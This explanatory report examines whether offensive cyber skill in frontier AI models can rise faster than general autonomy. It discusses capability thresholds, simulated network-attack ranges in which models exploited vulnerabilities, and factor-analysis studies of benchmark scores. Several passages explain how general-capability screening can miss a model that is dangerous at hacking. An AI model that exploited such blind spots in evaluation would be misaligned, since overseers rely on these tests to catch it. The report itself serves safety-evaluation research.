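# Can dangerous cyber capability outrun general autonomy in frontier AI models?

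## What cyber skill, general autonomy and capability thresholds are

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Their developers and some governments test them for skills that could do serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. Scores on very different tests, including ordinary mathematics and programming tests, tend to rise together from one generation of models to the next.

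Safety testing relies on that pattern. If dangerous skills always rise together, testing one gives warning of the others, and a developer can watch a few broad scores and investigate more closely only when they change. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, suggests a similar approach. Developers would first sort models by the computing power used to train them, then compare each with a reference model to see whether its general capability has changed in ways that matter for the risk in question. If one skill can rise without the others, this screening could miss a model that is dangerous in one field but looks safe overall.

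Cyber skill is the ability to hack, and general autonomy is the ability to carry out long tasks unaided. People easily confuse the two because a model that breaks into a network by itself shows both.

### Cyber skill

Cyber skill is a model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Defenders need the same ability, because they must find a weakness before they can repair it, but "cyber skill" on its own refers to offensive use.

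Cyber skill has two main parts. Vulnerability discovery is finding a weakness in software, and exploit development is turning a known weakness into unauthorised access or control. For example, a program might accept more text than it has set aside memory for. Discovery means spotting this flaw among a million lines of code. Exploit development means building an input that uses the flaw to take over the machine, despite the protections of a modern operating system. Someone who is good at one may be unable to do the other, and many real flaws never yield a working exploit.

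The difficulty of finding vulnerabilities and building exploits has long kept serious attacks rare. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) lists both among the stages whose cost confined complex attacks to well-resourced groups. An expert can take months to find a "zero-day", a weakness that the software's maker does not yet know about. AI models now do this work too. In expert-led tests described in InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), OpenAI's model found unknown vulnerabilities in a web browser and in the kernel (the core) of an operating system, and built working exploits.

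A real intruder needs more than these two abilities. Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, a taxonomy from a company that tests frontier models, also covers scouting the target, writing malicious software, using existing tools, tricking people into giving up passwords, and staying hidden. Irregular's terms differ slightly. It calls finding new flaws "vulnerability research" and reserves "discovery and identification" for recognising that a system has a known flaw.

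Irregular's taxonomy leaves out planning, agentic reasoning and the coordination of long operations because they are not unique to cybersecurity. Irregular acknowledges that weakness in these abilities commonly holds AI systems back in its tests. So a company whose business is measuring cyber skill distinguishes knowing how to hack from being able to run an operation, even though most attacks need both.

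### Narrow cyber tasks and cyber ranges

Two kinds of test roughly match that distinction. One is the narrow cyber task, a self-contained hacking challenge that tests one or a few skills. The usual form is "capture the flag", in which the model must exploit a weakness in a target to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag, which proves that it got in.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) keeps a large set of cyber tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results on 70 of them, graded by how much experience a person would need: 18 suit a technical person with little security background, 25 an apprentice with one to three years in the field, 19 a practitioner with three to ten, and 8 an expert with more than ten. The tasks cover finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, attacking websites, breaking cryptography, and reverse engineering,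 which means working out what a program does without its source code.

Such tasks are easy to repeat and score, but the Frontier Model Forum points out two reasons they overstate a model's ability. The instructions name the goal, whereas a real attacker has to decide what to target, and the model's training data may have included solutions to some public challenges.

A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model must carry out an attack of many linked steps. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines across four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Because the steps are linked, a model that gets stuck on one may never reach the later ones, even if it could have completed them.

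The same model's results on the two kinds of test can look quite different. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that Anthropic's model succeeded on 73% of expert-level narrow tasks. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, but it did so in only 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The percentages are on different scales, so the gap between them is not meaningful by itself, but it does show why a capture-the-flag score should not be used to predict how a model will perform in a whole attack.

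Ranges also have weaknesses as evidence. In The Last Ones, the attacker starts with a foothold in the network, no defenders fight back, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI has since built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes one with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Constantin also reports a misconfiguration in the test. The successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and repaired their own tools, behaviour that AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

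That behaviour seems to involve more than hacking, which makes it unclear what a range score measures. When a model stalls partway through, as AISI notes, we can't tell why from the record of its progress. The model may have lacked the cyber skill for that step, or it may have failed to keep track of a long plan.

### General autonomy

General autonomy is the ability to plan and complete long, varied tasks in any field without human help. Examples include moving a company's payroll to new software and organising a conference. These tasks require breaking a vague goal into steps, noticing when a step has failed, changing the plan, and keeping track of the work for days. An assistant that can do this only for payroll does not have general autonomy.

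Autonomy within a cyberattack is therefore different from general autonomy. A model that finishes The Last Ones has certainly planned and persisted, which is some evidence of general autonomy. But all 32 steps are cyber tasks. The goal is fixed, the work happens at a computer terminal, and feedback comes quickly, since a stolen password either opens the next machine or does not. Organizing a conference is messier, so a model could become very persistent inside networks and still handle a dispute with a caterer badly.

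Even the usual measures of autonomy cover less than "any field". The research non-profit METR measures how long a software engineering task models can complete. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* presents its own cyber results alongside METR's and describes software engineering as a related but broader skillset. Software engineering is still only one technical field, and it overlaps a good deal with hacking, so comparing the two does not compare cyber skill with general autonomy.

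People also confuse general autonomy with the ability to automate AI research. The worry about automated research is that it could make the next models arrive much sooner. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists it as one of the three dangers that developers' policies most often cover, alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks. The paper separately lists autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself across servers and earns the money to keep running. METR also describes its study of autonomous capabilities and its tracking of recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build better AI) as separate projects.

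Skill at AI research and general autonomy overlap, but a model can have one without much of the other. A model might greatly speed up AI research with little autonomy if people choose the problems and check the answers. Another might run an office for a month but have no useful ideas about training neural networks. This matters because a developer's rating for AI research is often the closest thing it publishes to an autonomy rating. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, assesses biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, but has no separate heading for general autonomy.

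### Capability thresholds and frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for testing its strongest models and managing severe risks. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with such a framework. Nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. These safeguards may be better protection against theft of the model, limits on who can use it and for what, or a halt to release or even development until protections are ready. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and describe their thresholds, and a code of practice under the European Union's AI Act asks its signatories to define risk tiers in terms of what models can do.

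The Frontier Model Forum finds that most frameworks use variations of two thresholds for cyber. A model crosses the first when it can significantly help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the second when it can carry out an attack from start to finish with no human involved. The two thresholds require quite different amounts of autonomy. A human can supply the planning and persistence that a model lacks, so a model with great cyber skill that is poor at sustaining long tasks could still cross the first threshold.

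### Three meanings of "outrun"

The claim that cyber skill can outrun general autonomy is three separate claims, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

"Outrun" can mean a one-off jump in cyber skill relative to general capability. A model's general capability, *g*, is its overall level across many benchmarks, which statisticians extract as a "general factor". A straight line fitted to earlier models predicts a cyber score of *a* + *bg* for a new model. The residual is the new model's actual cyber score minus this prediction, and a jump is a large positive residual. It may disappear with the next model. The jump is measured against general capability, which is not quite the same as general autonomy, because a model can answer hard questions in every subject and still fail to stay on track in a long task.

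"Outrun" can mean that cyber capability keeps growing faster than general autonomy over many models. Comparing the two rates requires a common unit, such as the length of task a model can complete, measured in hours of expert work. Suppose this length doubles every four months for hacking and every eight months for other tasks. After two years, it has grown 64-fold for hacking and 8-fold for other tasks, even though no single model made a large leap.

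A one-time jump in capability is hard to distinguish from the start of a faster trend while it is happening. In May 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded its earlier cyber trend, but said it was unclear whether they were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend. The comparison was also with earlier cyber results, so it doesn't show that cyber skill outran other abilities, which may have sped up at the same time.

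"Outrun" can also mean that a model crosses the danger threshold for cyber skill before it crosses any threshold for autonomy. This can happen even when the two abilities are perfectly correlated, because the thresholds may differ. Suppose every model scores the same for cyber skill as for autonomy, and the danger threshold is 60 for cyber skill and 75 for autonomy. A model that scores 65 on both is dangerous as a hacker but not yet as an autonomous agent, even though its residual is zero. A perfect correlation rules out only the one-off jump. Cyber skill can still grow faster than autonomy, since the correlation is exactly 1 even if cyber skill gains two points for every point that autonomy gains.

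There is no reason to expect the cyber and autonomy thresholds to be equally high. Developers derive thresholds from threat models, which describe how an ability could lead to severe harm, and an ability becomes harmful when it is good enough to overcome the obstacles to that harm. How well companies defend their networks has no obvious connection to how hard AI research is.

OpenAI's framework for rating its models has a High level, which calls for safeguards before release, and above it a Critical level, which calls for them during development as well. In November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), the company rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol Critical for cybersecurity. For AI self-improvement, it rated Astra High and Sol below High. Sol therefore reached the top level for hacking without reaching even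 the lower one for AI research. This could mean that cyber skill is pulling away from other abilities, but the ratings would look the same if a single underlying ability drove both skills, Astra had slightly more of it than Sol, and the High threshold for self-improvement happened to fall between them.

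## How factor analysis finds one general capability in benchmark scores

Ratings for two models cannot show whether one ability underlies different skills, but scores for many models on many benchmarks provide better evidence. If one ability underlies them all, a model that does well on one benchmark should do well on the others, and statisticians can measure how closely the scores fit this pattern.

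Factor analysis comes from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman found that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a single "general intelligence", *g*, to explain it. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports that people's scores on different mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, and that the general factor accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in scores. Psychologists still disagree about whether *g* is a real capacity or only a convenient summary of the correlations, though the arithmetic is the same either way. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) extends that dispute to AI models.

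### From a table of scores to one component

The analysis starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how much their scores vary, so the analyst standardises each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. A score of +1 then means one standard deviation above the models' average on that benchmark.

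The next step is to compute the correlation between every pair of columns. A correlation of 1 means the scores on two benchmarks lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. For *K* benchmarks, the correlations form a *K*-by-*K* grid called the correlation matrix, with 1s down the diagonal because each benchmark correlates perfectly with itself.

Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always give a larger variance. These weights are the first eigenvector of the correlation matrix, and the variance of the sum is the first eigenvalue. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Each standardised benchmark has a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues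 add up to *K*, and the first eigenvalue divided by *K* is the share of the total variance that the first component captures.

Suppose four benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.7. Because the correlations are equal, each benchmark gets the same weight, ½. The variance of the weighted sum is ½ × ½, or a quarter, of the total of the 16 numbers in the correlation matrix. Four of those numbers are 1 and twelve are 0.7, so they total 12.4. The first eigenvalue is a quarter of that, 3.1 out of a possible 4, or 77.5% of the variance. The other three eigenvalues are 0.3 each.

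A benchmark's loading is its correlation with the component. The loading equals the benchmark's weight times the square root of the eigenvalue, which here is ½ × 1.76 = 0.88 for each benchmark. The square of the loading, 0.775, is the share of the benchmark's variance that the component explains.

Some papers report weights instead of loadings, which can mislead readers. Krakauer reports weights of 0.44 to 0.46 for five benchmarks. With a first eigenvalue of 4.50, these correspond to loadings of 0.93 or more. The weights look weak next to 0.88 because five equal weights have to be 0.45 each.

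### What factor analysis does differently

A benchmark score partly reflects what other benchmarks also measure and partly reflects things specific to that benchmark, such as its subject, its format or luck. Factor analysis separates these two parts, which principal component analysis mixes. It assumes that each standardised score equals a shared factor multiplied by the benchmark's loading, plus a specific part that is uncorrelated with the factor and with every other benchmark's specific part. The correlation between two benchmarks is then the product of their loadings. The share of a benchmark's variance that the shared factor explains is called its communality, and the rest is its uniqueness.

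In the four-benchmark example, each loading must be about 0.84, because 0.84 × 0.84 is about 0.7. The factor then accounts for 70% of the variance, compared with 77.5% for the first principal component, which also includes some benchmark-specific variation. In general, if *K* benchmarks all correlate at *r*, the first principal component accounts for a share of *r* + (1 − *r*)/*K*. At a correlation of 0.7, the share is 85% for two benchmarks and 72.5% for twelve, so a high percentage from only a few benchmarks is less impressive than it looks.

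The two methods also differ in how the leftover parts of the scores correlate. In the example, once factor analysis has removed the shared factor, the leftover parts of the four scores are uncorrelated. After principal component analysis, they correlate at −⅓, even though the benchmarks have only one thing in common, because they must sum to zero. If one is positive, at least one other must be negative.

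After removing the first component from five benchmarks, Krakauer found that seven of the ten pairs correlated negatively, with an average of −0.24, and concluded that skill in one area comes at the expense of skill in another. But five equally weighted benchmarks that shared only a single factor would average −0.25 after the same step, so the negative average is weak evidence of a trade-off. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics (the MATH benchmark) still correlated at 0.59 with graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), and school arithmetic (GSM8K) at 0.53 with writing short programs (HumanEval), which suggests that some skills group together beneath the general one.

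In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) applied factor analysis and principal component analysis to the same table of benchmark scores. They compared the results with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Across 13 models, the average of the factor scores correlated with the Arena ratings at 0.73, and the principal component score at only 0.28. A plain average of the raw benchmark scores had a higher correlation than either, at about 0.86, so the stronger reason to use factor analysis is its account of what benchmarks share, rather than its ability to predict which model people prefer.

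### Telling a factor from chance

Even a table of random numbers will have a largest eigenvalue above 1, so statisticians use parallel analysis to judge whether an eigenvalue from real scores is larger than chance would produce. They shuffle each column separately, so that a row no longer holds the scores of one model, and compute the eigenvalues again. They repeat this thousands of times and commonly keep a component only if its eigenvalue is larger than 95% of those from the shuffled tables.

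The hurdle is much higher with fewer models. In Krakauer's shuffles of four benchmarks, it was 1.81 for 22 models but 2.44 for eight. With eight models, then, chance alone produces a first component with at least 61% of the variance about one time in twenty. The 3.1 in the worked example would clear either hurdle.

An older test, the Kaiser rule, keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, which means the component explains more variance than a single benchmark contributes. The rule tends to keep too many components in small samples. When Krakauer analysed nine models on six benchmarks, the second eigenvalue was 1.49, which passes the Kaiser rule but is well below the 1.92 threshold from parallel analysis.

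Ilić and Gignac point out that parallel analysis is fallible too, picking the wrong number of factors in about a quarter of cases. In their data it indicated one factor, but a one-factor model reproduced the correlations poorly.

### One large factor and what sits beside it

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports the clearest single-factor result. It applies factor analysis to the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Parallel analysis supported one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. Loadings ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond.

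Two of the ten benchmarks are agentic, meaning that the model has to take a series of actions instead of giving one answer. Terminal Bench, which sets tasks in a computer's command line, had a loading of 0.83, and τ-Bench, which tests conversational agents, had a loading of 0.82. Squaring a loading gives the share of the differences between models that the general factor accounts for, which is about 70% for Terminal Bench and 67% for τ-Bench. So agentic skill rose and fell with the other skills, but the general factor leaves close to a third of the variation unexplained, which could be a separate ability or noise.

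Ilić and Gignac used a larger sample of 591 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Most were small, with a median size of about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Scores on the 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, more than is usual in people. They acknowledge that this may partly be because the tests resembled one another. The general factor could not fully explain how strongly tests of reading and of factual knowledge correlated with each other, so they used a bifactor model, in which every test has a loading on the general factor and some also have a loading on a narrower factor.

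A bifactor model also performed best in *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed individual answers on six benchmarks by more than 4,000 language models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking. The researchers compared six possible structures by how well each reproduced the correlations and predicted answers held back from the analysis. On the prediction measure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a single factor scored 0.90, while the bifactor model, with a general factor plus one for each benchmark, scored 0.95. Six unrelated factors predicted equally well but reproduced the correlations worse. Letting the bifactor model's narrower factors correlate improved the match to the correlations slightly, but its prediction score fell to 0.77, a sign that it was fitting noise.

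Hardy and colleagues also tested how far such scores can be trusted by rating the reliability of the link between a model's size and its performance. A rating of 1 would mean that size has the same effect regardless of who made the model and how they tuned it. The rating was 0.53 for raw benchmark scores and 0.97 for the general factor, though the two figures come from different calculations and are only roughly comparable. Skill specific to the instruction-following benchmark had almost no link with size and depended on how developers had tuned the model, which is a clear case of a narrow skill changing without the general one.

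Ranking models by the general factor gave broadly the same order as the leaderboard, except at the very top. Of the roughly 40 models in the leaderboard's top 1%, only one stayed in the top 1% when the researchers re-ranked them by the general factor, although about 90% stayed in the top 10%. This is a problem for safety testing, which mostly concerns the few strongest models.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that several benchmarks share something besides the general factor. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* is a principal component analysis of the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 39 benchmarks into one general capability score. The first component captured about half the variance, and all of its published weights were positive. Under parallel analysis, the second component was borderline significant and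 the rest were consistent with noise.

The second component has its largest positive weights on agentic tasks: The Agent Company (simulated office work), OSUniverse and OSWorld (operating a desktop computer), and a test built on the factory-building game Factorio. Its negative weights are on two vision tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The component became known as "Claudiness" because the five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude. GPT-5 is among the five lowest.

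The second component is constructed to be uncorrelated with the first, so a high score on it means that a model is better at agentic tasks, compared with vision and mathematics, than its general level would suggest. Of these results, this is the closest to direct evidence that something like autonomy can vary separately from general capability. But it is fragile, because many models lacked scores on many benchmarks and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates from the five most similar models. This may have strengthened existing patterns.

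### Why the studies count different numbers of factors

The studies disagree partly because they used different tests. Factor analysis can find a common factor only if several benchmarks share it. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* and found three factors, which they named reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Together, these explained 82% of the variance. The language modelling factor rested on four tests of how well a model predicts ordinary text or recognises correct grammar. Neither Ilić and Gignac nor Haznitrama and colleagues included tests of that kind, so they could not have found such a factor.

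Models tuned to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modelling, so the factors reflected a real difference between models. Even so, the three factors were positively correlated with one another, at 0.22 to 0.51, and the 27 tasks correlated at 0.56 on average. Burnell and colleagues concluded that capabilities are "not monolithic", which is compatible with a general factor underlying all three.

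The choice of factors to report also matters, because the same correlations can support quite different descriptions. For example, two mathematics tests and two language tests might correlate at 0.80 within each subject and 0.48 across subjects. One analyst could describe this with a general factor on which all four tests have loadings of 0.8, plus a second factor that separates the subjects, with loadings of +0.4 for the mathematics tests and −0.4 for the language tests. Another could describe two uncorrelated skills, mathematics and language, with each test having a loading of 0.85 on its own skill and 0.28 on the other. Both descriptions reproduce every correlation exactly, so the data cannot determine which is right. Statisticians call converting one description into the other a rotation.

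This helps to explain why Maimon and colleagues found eight separate skills in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. The eight include general language understanding, reading long documents, specialised knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. Their method assumes that the skills are uncorrelated, so it cannot produce a general factor above them. Anything common to all the tasks has to be spread across the eight skills.

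The researchers also used a generous standard for how many factors to keep, combining the Kaiser rule with a requirement that the factors explain 85% of the variance. The same eight skills reappeared when they left out a random 30% of the models, but some of those skills are only weakly related to the tasks. No task has a loading above 0.38 on "social and ethical judgment", so that skill explains at most about 14% of the variance in any one task.

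A third source of disagreement is the choice of models. A sample that mixes old and new AI models makes any two benchmarks correlate, because older models are worse at almost everything. Similarly, children's height and vocabulary correlate strongly in a sample aged four to sixteen, but hardly at all among ten-year-olds. Krakauer tested this on 19 models with scores on five benchmarks. The first component captured 90% of the variance, and 77% after Krakauer removed the part of each score that a model's release date predicts. Progress over time therefore makes the general factor look stronger, but doesn't fully explain it.

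Krakauer also divided the models by release date and analysed four benchmarks within each period: MMLU (a broad test of academic knowledge), GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval. The first component captured 92% of the variance for models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for the next six months, and 64% from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer attributes the decline to a change in how developers improved their models. At first they all used larger models and more data, but later they specialised, mainly by training some models to reason at length before answering.

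The fall to 64% is weak evidence that the general factor is weakening, because the last period contains only four models with complete scores. Parallel analysis is impossible with so few, and even with eight models, chance alone can produce a first component of that size. The two periods before it had eight and seven models, and neither showed a second factor that passed the test. The general factor could plausibly weaken as developers specialise, which would matter a great deal for predicting cyber skill from general capability, but these numbers do not establish that it has.

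Large samples can also mislead, because many entries on public leaderboards are slightly altered copies of the same few models. Hardy and colleagues warn that these copies make results look more precise than they are and bias them towards the most copied families. Ilić and Gignac cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591, largely to avoid this problem.

### What the batteries leave out

The number of factors a study reports applies only to the skills its benchmarks test. Very few of the benchmarks in these studies resemble hacking, and not many resemble long work without supervision.

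| Study | Cyber tasks | Agentic tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | None | None |
| Ilić and Gignac | Multiple-choice questions on computer security, as part of a "Miscellaneous" score | None |
| Maimon and colleagues | None among the tasks that define the eight skills | None; all 44 tasks classify or generate text |
| Epoch AI | None among the benchmarks with the largest weights | Several, including The Agent Company and OSWorld |
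| Haznitrama and colleagues | None | Terminal Bench and τ-Bench |
| Krakauer | None in the batteries analysed | None in the batteries analysed |
| Hardy and colleagues | None | None |

The one cyber entry in the table probably measures how many facts a model has absorbed. Ilić and Gignac combined the computer security questions with others on marketing and global facts, and the combined score correlated at 0.99 with a score for law, business ethics and philosophy. The agentic tests are more relevant here, but operating a desktop or a command line for one task is very different from doing days of varied work.

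A general factor can be a poor predictor of performance on tests outside its battery. Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten models on Raven's matrices, visual puzzles that involve finding the missing pattern in a grid. Scores on the image version had a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' average on eleven standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, but the correlation is much lower than the 75% in the team's factor analysis would suggest.

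If we added a fifth benchmark, for hacking, to the four-benchmark example, and it had no correlation with the other four, the first eigenvalue would still be 3.1 and the loadings of the original four would still be 0.88. Anyone who analysed only those four would get 77.5% whether hacking followed general capability closely or not at all.

Including one hacking benchmark would not reveal a separate cyber factor either. In the example, it would add an eigenvalue of exactly 1, which is too low for even the generous Kaiser rule, and factor analysis would treat it as variance unique to that benchmark. Two hacking benchmarks that correlate at 0.7 with each other and at zero with the rest would produce a second eigenvalue of 1.7. But in Krakauer's shuffles of six benchmarks and nine models, a second factor needed an eigenvalue of 1.92 to count. A study of that size would therefore report a single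 general factor and miss a cyber skill completely independent of it.

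## How far one skill can depart from a strong correlation

Suppose a hacking benchmark were added to the battery and followed general capability as closely as the four benchmarks in the worked example. Its loading would be 0.88, so the general component would explain 77.5% of its variance. The residual standard deviation would be the square root of the remaining 0.225, which is 0.47. A model's hacking score would therefore typically lie about half a standard deviation above or below the score that its general capability predicts.

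If, for illustration, one standard deviation equals twelve months of progress, the typical departure of about half a standard deviation is nearly six months. If the residuals also follow a bell curve, about one model in six is at least that far ahead of its prediction, and about one in 44 is more than eleven months ahead.

Departures shrink slowly as the correlation rises, because the residual standard deviation is the square root of 1 − *r*².

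| Correlation with general capability | Variance left unexplained | Residual standard deviation | Typical departure at 12 months per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 75% | 0.87 | 10.4 months |
| 0.70 | 51% | 0.71 | 8.6 months |
| 0.80 | 36% | 0.60 | 7.2 months |
| 0.90 | 19% | 0.44 | 5.2 months |
| 0.95 | 10% | 0.31 | 3.7 months |
| 0.99 | 2% | 0.14 | 1.7 months |

The loading of 0.88 also makes prediction look easier than it is, because the component includes the benchmark it is supposed to predict. Predicting one of the four benchmarks from the sum of the other three gives a correlation of only 0.78, which leaves 39% of the variance unexplained and a typical departure of about seven and a half months. A developer who uses general scores to decide whether a model needs cyber testing has to rely on this weaker correlation, because they don't have the cyber score yet.

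A residual can reflect luck and how a model responds to being tested, as well as skill. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, including a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the test's 1,000 questions, and the scoring counted every refusal as wrong. Its score would produce a large negative residual that reflects safety training and reveals little about what the model knows.

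### How a shared trend produces a correlation

Mixing old and new models raises correlations, sometimes by a lot. Suppose the scores on two skills are each the sum of a shared trend and a part that is independent of everything else. Across models from several years, the trend has a variance of 9 and each independent part has a variance of 1. The covariance between the two skills is then 9 and each skill has a variance of 10, so their correlation is 0.9. Among models released on the same date, the trend is the same for every model, so the correlation is zero.

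With these numbers, a model's score on one skill would predict its score on the other well, mainly because the first score indicates roughly when the model was released. But if two models were released in the same month, knowing which was better at the first skill would not help predict which was better at the second.

*The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, reports a strong rank correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date across 757 models. A rank correlation compares the models' order by capability with their order by release date, ignoring the size of the gaps between them.

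Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between 15 benchmarks, chosen so that at least five models had scores on both benchmarks in every pair. The median correlation was 0.73 over all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Models that do well on a mathematics test therefore tend to do well on coding tests almost as reliably as on other mathematics tests.

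Epoch AI warns that the range of model release dates strongly affects these correlations. METR's time-horizon results run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other benchmarks. In a shorter note on the same analysis, Epoch AI adds that wide date ranges help explain some high correlations on benchmarks where current models do differ.

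Rank correlations can also miss jumps in a single skill. If the model that ranks first on two benchmarks becomes ten times better on one of them, it still ranks first on both, so the rank correlation does not change.

### Comparing models of the same age

An analyst can remove the shared trend by fitting a line to each benchmark's scores over time, subtracting it, and correlating what is left, or by comparing only models from the same period. If the correlation survives, models that are good at one skill for their age also tend to be good at the other; otherwise, the shared trend produced it.

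Both methods measure how well one skill predicts another among models of similar age. For a developer with a new model to test, that is usually more useful to know than whether one ability underlies both skills. Neither method tests for a shared ability cleanly, because newer models are more capable, and if a single ability drives every score, subtracting the date trend removes much of that ability's variation.

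In Krakauer's small sample, the first component remained large after this adjustment. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a larger sample from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in July 2026. It included 96 model configurations (each one model at one reasoning setting) with scores on all twelve benchmarks. The first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the total variance. Zhu also extracted three factors, and the first accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the three explained together. That share fell to 59.6% after Zhu subtracted each benchmark's date trend.

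The size of this drop is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from a fall of 32.7 percentage points to a rise of 5.3, so the adjustment may have made no difference. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the share started at 90.2% and fell by 24.1 points. One factor still dominated in both analyses, which is evidence against the extreme case where skills share only a trend.

Desai and colleagues tried the other method, splitting their models into 27 released before October 2024 and 26 released from then on. Benchmarks meant to measure the same capability, such as reasoning, should correlate more strongly with each other than with benchmarks of knowledge or comprehension. They didn't in either half. The average difference in correlation was −0.01 among the older models and 0.00 among the newer ones. Each half still covers a fairly long period, though. Also, none of the tests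 required a model to take more than one turn, so we can't infer from the result how agentic skills behave.

### Range, ceilings and missing scores

Studying only similar models lowers a correlation even when the relationship between the skills is unchanged. For the benchmark with a loading of 0.88, the correlation falls to 0.68 among models whose general capability varies half as much, and to 0.42 among those with a quarter of the original variation. The residual standard deviation is 0.47 in every case. Because of this effect, called range restriction, a correlation alone doesn't show how far a skill departs from its prediction, whether the correlation is high across many years or low among today's leading models. The residual standard deviation, in fixed units, is a better guide.

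The way models enter a sample can even reverse a correlation. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) compared scores on competition mathematics (MATH) and a reasoning benchmark, MuSR. The correlation was about +0.5 across 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard and −0.64 among 188 mostly well-known models with more detailed results. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to the mix of model sizes, but controlling for size leaves the correlations at +0.32 and −0.63, so something else must be involved. Selection is a plausible explanation. If models become well known by being good at something, a well-known model that is poor at mathematics is probably good at something else.

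Saturation, where the best models get nearly everything right, usually lowers correlations among those models because their order depends on luck. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) describes pairs of models that each answered at least 171 of 180 questions correctly and differed by a single answer. Saturation also hides large departures from a correlation, because a model that could solve problems far harder than any on the test gets the same 100% as one that can barely solve every problem on it. The stronger model's residual then looks small.

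Saturation can also look like a change in the structure of abilities. Sha and Zhao measure that structure with "effective dimensionality", the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. It equals 1 when a single component accounts for all the variation, and is about 1.6 in the four-benchmark example. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests AI agents on fixing real software bugs, effective dimensionality fell as the agents improved, as if their abilities were becoming more alike. But it did not fall on the 70 tasks where the spread of results had hardly changed.

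On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the pattern did hold after correcting for changes in spread. The effective dimensionality was 2.65 among the weakest models, fell to 1.40 among fairly strong ones, and rose to 2.52 among the strongest. Sha and Zhao suggest that the strongest models differ more because their developers trained them in different ways. Grouping models by total score restricts the range within each group, so the exact values are unreliable. But if the rise among the strongest models is real, general capability predicts individual skills less well for the models that safety testers worry about most.

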